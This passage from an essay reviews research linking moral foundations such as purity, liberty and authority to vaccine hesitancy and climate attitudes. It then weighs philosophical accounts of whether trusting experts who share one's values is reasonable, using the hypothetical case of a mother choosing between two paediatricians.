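Very hesitant parents cared more about purity and liberty, and less about authority, than parents with low hesitancy, though plenty of people who care about purity are happy to vaccinate. The abstract describes very hesitant parents as "twice as likely" to emphasise purity, which overstates the difference. If half of the low-hesitancy parents had high purity scores, an odds ratio of 2.15 would mean that about 68% of the very hesitant parents did.

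In another analysis, Amin and colleagues treated hesitancy as a score from 0 to 10. A purity score 10 points higher, out of 30, was associated with about 1.3 more points of hesitancy, and the same increase in authority with about 1.6 fewer.

This is some of the best evidence for the extended theory, because the results hardly changed when the researchers controlled for ideology. The hesitant parents weren't especially conservative either. Conservatives made up 31% of the low-hesitancy group and 32% of the high-hesitancy group. Liberals made up 45% of the low-hesitancy group and 29% of the high-hesitancy group, which had more moderates and libertarians.

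Several things weaken this result. One of the liberty questions asked whether the government interferes too much in people's lives, and anyone who resents compulsory vaccination would probably say yes. The analyses didn't control for religion, which is closely related to purity scores. A second study replicated the links with purity and liberty, but the link with authority was no longer statistically significant.

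Surveys in other countries found something similar for purity. In an Australian study by Ingrid Rossen and colleagues, people who rejected vaccines combined low respect for authority with high concern for purity, according to Pacific Standard's *The Complex Ethical Codes of Anti-Vaxxers*. This mix is unusual because low respect for authority is more typical of the left, while high concern for purity is more typical of religious conservatives. Both rejecters and undecided people also scored high on liberty.

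The other foundations are less consistent. Kelly Ann Schmidtke and colleagues surveyed people in Britain during the pandemic and got the opposite results from Rossen's team for both care and authority:

| Foundation | Amin and colleagues, US | Rossen's team, Australia | Schmidtke's team, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | No link | More hesitant | Less hesitant |
| Authority | Less hesitant | Less hesitant | More hesitant |
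| Purity | More hesitant | More hesitant | More hesitant |

Even the purity result doesn't always appear. *Why we should care about moral foundations*, a study of the pandemic in Canada, Britain and the United States, found that purity predicted lower vaccination intentions in its first American sample, but liberty predicted them instead in the second.

Most of this research is correlational, but Winters, Christie and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations messaging to improve vaccine attitudes*, ran an experiment with parents in Argentina. They found that a message about purity raised trust in vaccines by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale. The effect was clearest among parents whose children were already vaccinated. They detected no effect among parents of undervaccinated children, but the sample included few of them.

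### Foundations and worldviews during the pandemic

American attitudes to vaccines became much more partisan when COVID-19 arrived. Wolsko and Marino (2025), in *Integrating sociocultural theories to inform public health response*, compared moral foundations with Kahan's individualism and hierarchy scales. They surveyed 511 Americans on 3 November 2020, the day of the presidential election, and 514 on 23 February 2021. All participants were unvaccinated and came from Mechanical Turk.

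The table gives correlations. "Official sources" are scientists, physicians, the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the local health department. "Distrust" means agreeing that the government can't be relied on to make sure the vaccines are safe and effective.

| Measure | Likely to get vaccinated, Nov. 2020 | Likely to get vaccinated, Feb. 2021 | Distrust, Feb. 2021 | Trust in official sources, Nov. 2020 |
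|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .25 | .06 | .06 | .43 |
| Fairness | .22 | .13 | −.02 | .45 |
| Loyalty | .03 | −.13 | .39 | .24 |
| Authority | .02 | −.17 | .39 | .21 |
| Purity | −.01 | −.24 | .46 | .15 |
| Individualism | −.24 | −.40 | .39 | −.15 |
| Hierarchy | −.26 | −.35 | .39 | −.31 |
| Conservatism | −.12 | −.32 | .37 | −.07 |

The last column comes closest to testing Schwabe's claim about authorities. Scores on all five foundations correlated positively with trust, and fairness was the best predictor of the five. People with higher purity scores trusted official sources slightly more, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the parent who dislikes injections. Some participants may have picked high numbers throughout the survey, but this is unlikely to explain correlations as large as those for care and fairness.

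Purity, however, had the strongest correlation with distrust, and it remained important when Wolsko and Marino analysed all the measures together. Each extra point of purity went with 0.88 more points of distrust on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.38 for individualism and 0.10 for conservatism.

The difference may be because purity makes people suspicious of vaccines in particular and not of experts in general. But it could also be because the country had a new president by February, or because the second survey excluded anyone who had been vaccinated or had an appointment, which left a more reluctant group.

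Individualism was the most consistent predictor of whether people expected to get vaccinated. Wolsko and Marino conclude that moral values and worldviews were much more powerful predictors than politics. But worldviews are hard to separate from politics when the individualism scale includes statements such as "It's not the government's business to try to protect people from themselves". Controlling for responses to such statements leaves little effect of politics to detect.

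The foundations are also hard to separate. Purity and authority correlated at about .8 in both surveys. In February, people with higher authority scores were less likely to expect to get vaccinated, but in the joint analysis, authority predicted a greater likelihood. This positive link may be real, since Amin and colleagues also found that respect for authority went with less hesitancy. It could also be a statistical artifact of separating two such closely correlated scores.

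In November, people who cared more about purity tended to think the virus was less dangerous (a correlation of −.52), which is the most awkward result for the theory. If concern for purity evolved to protect people from infection, those who care most about it should have been the most worried. Loyalty and authority had almost the same correlation with perceived risk, so the result probably has more to do with what conservatives were hearing about the virus that year than with disgust.

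### Counties and tweets

County records show how many people were vaccinated, which surveys of intentions do not. Dong, Nixon and Gardner (2024), in *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates*, found that the Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote was the factor most strongly associated with the percentage of a US county's population that received no vaccine, followed by median household income.

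In 2022, Nils Karl Reimer, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that fewer people were vaccinated in counties where residents cared more about purity, and more were vaccinated where residents cared more about fairness and loyalty. These associations remained after the researchers allowed for how each county voted, its demographic make-up, and practical obstacles to getting a vaccine.

*Behind political affiliation* (2025) reports that vaccination rates also varied among Republican counties, by as much as 5.8 percentage points depending on how strongly residents supported particular political leaders. How long a county had favoured its party made a difference of about 1.5 points. Attachment to a leader isn't one of the moral foundations, though it might partly result from them.

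County data can't show which people stayed unvaccinated. A county with many churchgoers might have a high average purity score and a low vaccination rate because the churchgoers refused the vaccine, or because young men who never go to church didn't bother to get it.

Weinzierl and Harabagiu (2022), in *From Hesitancy Framings to Vaccine Hesitancy Profiles*, collected about nine million tweets on COVID-19 vaccines and identified 113 "framings", short statements of the points people were making. One is that governments hide information about vaccine safety. Only 38 of the 113 contained misinformation, and 25 were in favour of trusting vaccines.

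A linguist and a public health expert then marked which moral foundations each framing implied, and they agreed closely (0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Harm appeared in 45 framings, subversion of authority in 44, loyalty in 9 and cheating in 8.

This can still fit with Amin and colleagues' finding that hesitant parents scored no higher on care than other parents. Both results make sense if nearly everyone cares about harm but people disagree about where it will come from, which is roughly what Kurt Gray would predict. Two mothers can have the same care score and both be trying to protect their children, even if only one of them vaccinates.

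The labels are also loose. For example, the framing that nobody knows whether the vaccines will protect against future variants counts as betrayal, although it was reasonable in early 2021. Weinzierl and Harabagiu used the labels to help a program recognise whether a tweet agreed with a framing, and didn't measure the tweet writers' moral foundations.

### Climate change

The evidence suggests that purity scores don't measure a general distrust of scientists, which would lead people with high scores to doubt climate science too. In a survey that Janis Dickinson and colleagues reported in 2016, Americans with higher care and fairness scores were more willing to change their lifestyles to limit climate change, and so, to a lesser degree, were those with higher purity scores. Feinberg and Willer's message about dirty air and water also made conservatives more likely to believe in global warming.

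Concern for purity may therefore make people worry about contamination wherever they see it, whether in a syringe or in a river. This fits the theory but limits its predictions, because researchers can't tell from a high purity score which of the two a person will notice.

In 2016 Matthew Hornsey and colleagues pooled 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. Political affiliation was the strongest demographic predictor of belief in climate change, and values, ideologies and worldviews predicted that belief better than education or knowledge did. These findings support the idea that people's values affect what they believe about the climate, but they don't show that moral foundations are the values responsible.

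Another study by Hornsey's group, published in 2018, compared 25 countries. The link between conservatism and climate scepticism was strongest in the United States and weak in most of the other countries. As with trust in scientists, the link varies so much between countries that it probably depends more on what politicians say than on moral concerns.

A 2012 study by Kahan and colleagues raises a difficulty for the part of Schwabe's model that deals with intellectual character. Among the 1,540 Americans they studied, those who knew more science and were better with numbers were more divided over the risks of climate change. People on both sides seem to have used their skill to defend the view they already held. The finding doesn't refute Schwabe, who treats biases as failures of intellectual virtue, because people can be good with numbers without being open-minded. But it suggests that teaching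 people to reason better could leave the two sides as far apart as before.

### Do anchors and tribes exist?

None of these surveys asked people where their checking stopped. Wolsko and Marino's question about trust covered only official sources, so it would show that Frank distrusts the CDC but not that he trusts a former nurse. *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes*, a review, connects a strong concern for liberty with looking elsewhere for information, for instance to celebrities. But it cites different studies for the two findings, so it doesn't show that the people with high liberty scores are the ones listening to celebrities.

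An interviewer could find people's anchors by asking why they believe a claim, then why they believe the source, and so on until they have nothing more to add. Researchers who had measured the participants' foundation scores and politics some months earlier could see whether people with the same politics but different moral concerns stop at different anchors. They could also learn whether people have anything as orderly as a lattice, since many might stop after one step.

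The idea of Truth Tribes needs a separate test. Weinzierl and Harabagiu sorted 805,336 Twitter users into nine profiles by the framings they accepted or rejected, and Haidt's group once sorted Americans into four clusters by their foundation scores. But a program that sorts people into groups will produce groups even if people differ only gradually. A tribe should also be stable. Democrats lost most of their trust in the CDC within a year, so if they belong to a tribe, a tribe can change an important anchor quickly and remain a tribe.

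The claim that the groups can't understand each other looks the weakest. Many of the tweets that mention a framing reject it, and people have to know what a claim means to reject it. In 2012 Graham, Nosek and Haidt asked 2,212 Americans to fill in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. People correctly guessed which side cared more about each foundation but exaggerated the differences, and liberals were the least accurate.

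Feinberg and Willer found that few people trying to persuade the other side wrote arguments in terms of its values. They may have been unable to, or it may not have occurred to them. A fairer test would ask people directly to imitate their opponents. If Frank can write a defence of the school's vaccine rule that supporters believe one of them wrote, then he understands Elena's reasons and still disagrees with her.

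## Whether it is reasonable to trust people who share one's values

Elena and Frank each believe someone who seems to care about the right things. Psychologists can study how common this is and what causes it, but whether it is a mistake is a philosophical question about what people in Elena and Frank's position ought to rely on.

Suppose Helen has a one-year-old son who had a seizure during a fever last winter, and two qualified paediatricians disagree about whether he should have the measles vaccine now. The vaccine sometimes causes a fever, so it could bring on another seizure. Dr Lind says these seizures look terrifying but almost never do lasting harm, and that the boy should have the vaccine now. Dr Marsh says a second seizure could damage his brain, and that Helen should wait a few years. Dr Marsh goes to Helen's church, dislikes government interference as much as she does, and talks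 about letting a child's body grow strong naturally. Dr Lind talks about protecting other people's children. Dr Lind is right about the seizures, but Helen doesn't know that, and she feels much more comfortable with Dr Marsh.

### Telling two experts apart

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. By a novice he means someone who has no opinions of their own in the field, or none they trust enough to settle the matter. Hardwig had written that laypeople's trust in experts is blind. Goldman thinks it needn't be, because a novice who can't follow the experts' reasons may still have reasons to think that one expert's are better. He lists five places to look, which for Helen might work out like this:

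| Kind of evidence | What Helen might notice | How it could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Dr Lind answers all of Dr Marsh's points, and he doesn't answer hers | She may just be better at arguing |
| Agreement from other experts | Most paediatricians side with Dr Lind | They may be repeating one another |
| Credentials and ratings | The children's hospital sends its hardest cases to Dr Lind | The hospital may share her biases |
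| Interests and biases | Dr Marsh sells vitamins to parents who delay vaccines | Dr Lind may have something to gain too |
| Track record | Dr Lind's ointment cleared up a rash when Dr Marsh's didn't | It may have been luck |

How much the agreement of other experts should count depends on whether they reached their views independently. Suppose Helen starts out thinking a vaccine is as likely to be safe for her son as unsafe. She thinks a doctor would call it safe 80% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't. One doctor's approval then makes "safe" four times as likely as "unsafe", a probability of 80%. A second doctor who independently reaches the same view multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second doctor just repeats what the first one says, he would have agreed whether or not the vaccine was safe, so Helen should stay at 80%, no matter how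 many other doctors do the same.

Most real colleagues are somewhere in between. If a colleague would endorse Dr Lind's view 90% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5, which raises Helen's confidence to 86%. Goldman thinks a novice can often presume this much independence among scientists, since they criticise one another's work.

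Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that followers sometimes do add evidence. One reason to agree is that people choose whom to follow. If the nurses who have watched both doctors work all take their own children to Dr Lind, Helen has some reason to trust Dr Lind's judgment, even if none of the nurses has an independent opinion about seizures.

Evidence of bias is usually easier for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may mainly fund studies of drugs that already look promising. But it is still sensible for a parent to ask who paid for a study.

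Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Few people can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but on the day everyone will see whether the astronomers were right. Track records help Helen with rashes but not much with her actual question, because lasting harm from these seizures is so rare that her son will probably be fine whichever doctor is right. She needs somebody who has tracked outcomes in thousands of children, so she still has to decide whom to trust.

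### When it takes an expert to recognise one

Nguyen argues in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* that novices are even worse off in some fields. Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed a car. Laypeople can't test particle physics that directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if outsiders can't test it either directly or through a connected field. In such a field, only people who already have some expertise can recognise an expert.

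Nguyen thinks morality is one of the likeliest "cognitive islands", subjects in which people need expertise to recognise experts. A person with bad moral judgement won't recognise a wise adviser's moral advice as good. Medicine is not an island, because laypeople can see some of its results for themselves.

Helen's decision involves both kinds of field. What a seizure does to a child's brain is a medical question, but how much risk she should accept for her own son to protect a classmate with leukaemia is a moral one. On the moral question, she can judge which doctor is the better guide only by her own moral sense.

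The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded from this problem that moral experts are no use to anyone, since only people who don't need them can identify them. Nguyen answers that almost nobody is a complete beginner in morality. People with decent but imperfect judgement can recognise that a friend is a better judge than they are, for example because the friend reaches the same conclusions faster or keeps raising considerations that they come to see as important.

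### Rini's defence of partisan trust

If Helen has to use her own moral sense to choose a moral adviser, it is hard to see how she could avoid preferring people who share her values. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, defends a preference of this kind, arguing that it is not always a fault to give more weight to what members of one's own party say. Applied to Helen, the argument runs:

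1. People who share Helen's values agree with her on most moral questions.
2. Helen thinks her own answers to those questions are mostly right.
3. So, as far as she can tell, people who share her values are right about moral questions more often than other people are.
4. It is reasonable to give more weight to people who are right more often about the kind of question at issue.
5. So it is reasonable for Helen to give more weight to people who share her values when the question is a moral one.

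Everybody has to accept something like the second premise, though it may sound arrogant. If Helen thought one of her moral views was wrong, she would give it up.

Rini extends the argument to judgements about which facts matter politically. According to Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, she doesn't claim that party is a good guide on every factual question. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) adds that people with the same values often live in similar circumstances, so they may know things that outsiders don't. If Helen and Dr Marsh both live two hours from a hospital, he may understand better than Dr Lind what a seizure at three in the morning would be like for her. (Measles would also be two hours from a hospital.)

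#### What shared values don't show

The philosopher Alex Worsnip objects that someone can be good at judging which facts would matter if they were true without being good at judging which ones are true. Dr Marsh may see, as Helen does, that a risk of brain damage would matter more than almost anything else, but that is no reason to think he is right that there is such a risk.

One possible reply is that many factual questions are hard to separate from values. Helen could suspect that Dr Lind cares so much about vaccinating everyone that she plays down the risks. This is a fair reason to trust Dr Lind a little less, but people who dislike vaccines can also misjudge the risks, so Helen should suspect Dr Marsh for the same reason.

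*How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* reports a different problem, raised by Elise Woodard. Rini's argument needs people to have their values before they decide whom to trust. But in Matthew Levendusky's study of people whose position on an issue no longer matched their party's, 53% of the mismatches ended with the person changing position and only 28% with the person changing party. Positions on issues are not the same as basic values, though the evidence on moral foundation scores also leans towards adults' politics coming before their values.

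Goldman's point about followers shows why the order matters. If Helen and Dr Marsh arrived at their moral outlook independently, their agreement is some evidence that the outlook is sound. If they both absorbed it from the same pastor, they are like two followers of one guru, and their agreement is very weak evidence.

### Levy's defence of deferring to one's own side

Levy (2021), in *Bad Beliefs*, makes a broader claim than Rini, since he thinks deference to one's own side is often rational on factual questions too. In outline:

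1. Nobody can check most of what they need to know, so everyone has to rely on other people.
2. A source is worth relying on only if it is both competent and well disposed towards the listener.
3. People in the same group share many interests, so they are less likely to exploit one another than outsiders are, and the group's prestigious members probably know more than most people.
4. So it is generally rational to defer to prestigious members of one's own group.

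Levy's case rests on *higher-order evidence*, or evidence about the evidence, such as who believes a claim and how confident they are. People who go by it are responding to reasons, even when their resulting beliefs are false. He blames the false beliefs largely on a polluted information environment, in which the signs of a trustworthy source have become misleading. Similarly, a driver who reaches the wrong town because someone turned the road signs round hasn't driven badly. Levy therefore wants societies to manage the signs of trustworthiness, which he thinks respects people's autonomy because it gives them better evidence to reason from.

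Helen fits this account well. Dr Marsh has a medical licence, which is supposed to mean that a doctor's advice is sound. If the medical board lets him keep it while he tells parents things the rest of the profession knows to be false, the board is partly at fault.

Millar accepts that people should consider both competence and goodwill, and that belonging to the same group is some evidence of each, but he thinks people give it too much weight. Conservatives who believed the television host Tucker Carlson over the government scientist Anthony Fauci about COVID-19 vaccines knew that Carlson had no medical training. Even if they were sure of Carlson's goodwill and doubted Fauci's, they should have thought Fauci was more likely to be right.

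Party can also outweigh the quality of an argument. In a 2013 experiment by James Druckman and colleagues, which Millar describes, people read a strong argument on one side of a policy question and a weak argument on the other. They moved towards the side with the strong argument when party wasn't mentioned, but towards the other side when they heard that their own party's members of Congress supported it. Levy could say that it is sensible to defer to politicians who know more about policy, but these people had both arguments in front of them and could tell on their own which was better.

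Millar also argues that a speaker's goodwill matters less when they address everyone at once. A scientist who misled Republicans on national television would mislead Democrats too. This is a good point, but a speaker could still tell everyone a well-meant falsehood. Early in the pandemic, US officials told the public not to buy masks, partly because hospitals were running short. That gave people reason to trust official advice on masks a little less, whatever their values.

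Helen needs to know whether Dr Lind gives different advice to her own friends. If Dr Lind tells them the same thing, and had her own children vaccinated, she can't be singling out parents like Helen for bad advice.

If the two doctors were equal in every other respect, Millar would allow Helen to lean towards Dr Marsh. That would lead her to the wrong answer, but a reasonable method sometimes does. But Helen can easily find out that most paediatricians agree with Dr Lind, and belonging to the same church as Dr Marsh is not a good enough reason to think that Dr Marsh knows better than nearly all the others.

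Levy might reply that Helen doesn't trust those paediatricians either. But a review of his book *Bad Beliefs* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that he sometimes seems to assume that trusting people is enough to make it rational to defer to them. If it were, deferring to someone you trust could never be unreasonable. Yet someone who gives his savings to a swindler because he likes the man's handshake trusts him completely, and he still ought to have asked for the accounts.

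### Zagzebski's argument from self-trust

Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) starts from the trust people have in themselves. Everyone has to trust their own eyes, memory and reasoning, because they can't check these without using them. If Helen trusts her own judgement because she tries hard to get things right, consistency requires her to trust other people who try as hard and are as able. Some of them will be better placed than she is to answer a particular question, and she should treat them as authorities on it.

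Zagzebski's test for deferring to an authority, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, is whether a person carefully judges that she is more likely to form a belief that "survives my conscientious self-reflection" by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. An independent thinker can therefore defer on purpose, and the test counts even a thermometer as an authority.

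Zagzebski also thinks that an authority's belief should replace the reasons a person would otherwise have relied on, rather than be weighed against them. There is a simple case for this seemingly extreme view. Suppose Dr Lind is right about 90 out of 100 yes-or-no medical questions, and Helen overrules her on the ten where her own gut feeling is strongest. Helen gets more answers right than Dr Lind only if Dr Lind was wrong about more than five of those ten. Unless Helen can use her gut feelings to identify Dr Lind's rare mistakes, she does better by always following the doctor.

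The test itself is weak, because a belief can survive careful reflection and still be false. Helen might reflect honestly for weeks and conclude that Dr Marsh is her authority, because everything she reflects with, including her feelings about natural health, has the same source as her trust in him. Zagzebski would want her to judge as carefully as she can, which presumably includes finding out what other paediatricians think. That is good advice, but on this account Helen can still appeal only to her own judgement.

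### When a group can't be corrected

Helen could go on choosing advisers this way for years. Dr Marsh recommends a nurse, the nurse recommends a podcast, and each confirms what Helen already thinks. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can arise when people use their own abilities to choose experts, use those experts to check their abilities, and have no independent way to discover their mistakes. On a cognitive island, this can happen without anyone being lazy or acting in bad faith. For example, a racist who conscientiously looks for moral guidance will probably choose another racist.

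Listening to everyone equally is not a reliable alternative to trusting people who share one's values. Nguyen describes computer simulations by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let every source influence them. The results were good only if confident people tended to be right. Otherwise, the most entrenched beliefs spread whether or not they were true.

Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* uses *echo chamber* in a narrower sense and contrasts it with a bubble. People in a bubble don't hear other views, so hearing them may be enough to burst it. People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust outsiders, and contrary evidence may only strengthen their beliefs. If Dr Marsh has told Helen that other doctors will attack him because he threatens their income, then every doctor who says he is wrong seems to confirm his warning. She then gives no weight to the many paediatricians who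 agree with Dr Lind, and loses one of her best ways of finding out that she is mistaken. If Schwabe's Truth Tribes exist, they would be hard to correct for the same reason.

Most groups that share knowledge exclude some people, and the medical profession is stricter than most. Cardiff University's *Am I in an echo chamber?* suggests that echo chambers, unlike healthy communities, distrust people for being outsiders rather than for seeming unreliable. Members may find this hard to see, since an echo chamber usually supplies reasons for thinking that outsiders are unreliable.

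Helen could ask Dr Marsh what evidence would change his mind. If he describes a study that could show he was wrong, she can find out whether anyone has done it. If he says any such study would be corrupt, his confidence isn't based on studies, and she shouldn't take it as a sign that he knows the research.

### Does it matter where an intuition came from?

So far Helen has taken her own moral feelings for granted, including the feeling that there is something unclean about injecting a baby. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer argued that the origin of some intuitions is a reason to ignore them. His example was Greene's trolley dilemmas, where most people would pull a switch but not push a man. For most of human history, people could only kill each other at close quarters, so it makes sense that they evolved a horror of doing that and no special feeling about switches. But whether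 a method of killing existed in the Stone Age has no moral importance. Singer concluded that people should give no weight to the difference between the two reactions.

Arguments of this kind have two premises: that evolution or some other process produced the intuition, and that the process would have produced the intuition whether or not it was true. The argument fails without the second premise, because human eyesight also evolved and people are right to trust it.

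Critics have made two main replies. Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that the argument would also undermine Singer's own utilitarian ethics, which depends on the belief that suffering is bad, because evolution presumably explains that belief too. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek answered in 2012 that natural selection would not have favoured equal concern for all strangers, so the principle that everyone's good counts the same must come from reason. That may save the principle, but it doesn't explain why the belief that suffering is bad should be exempt. Selim Berker argued in 2009 that Singer's conclusion doesn't depend on the science. It depends on the judgement that closeness doesn't matter morally, which is itself an intuition.

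The argument is stronger against an intuition that leads to a factual belief, because the belief can be compared with the facts. If disgust evolved to keep people away from rotten food and infected wounds, it is a rough guide to infection in those cases. But a needle going into a baby would provoke disgust whether the syringe held a vaccine or something dangerous, so Helen's unease is no evidence that the vaccine will hurt her son. The case for an evolved sense of purity is weak, and she may have learned the feeling at church instead. If the people who taught her would have felt the same about a safe vaccine as about a dangerous one, her unease is still no evidence about the risk.

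Helen's preference for people like herself may have better origins. If her ancestors depended on members of their own group and habitually trusted them, they would often have been trusting people who meant well. Dr Marsh probably does mean well, and Helen may be right to feel that he does, but he could still be wrong about seizures.
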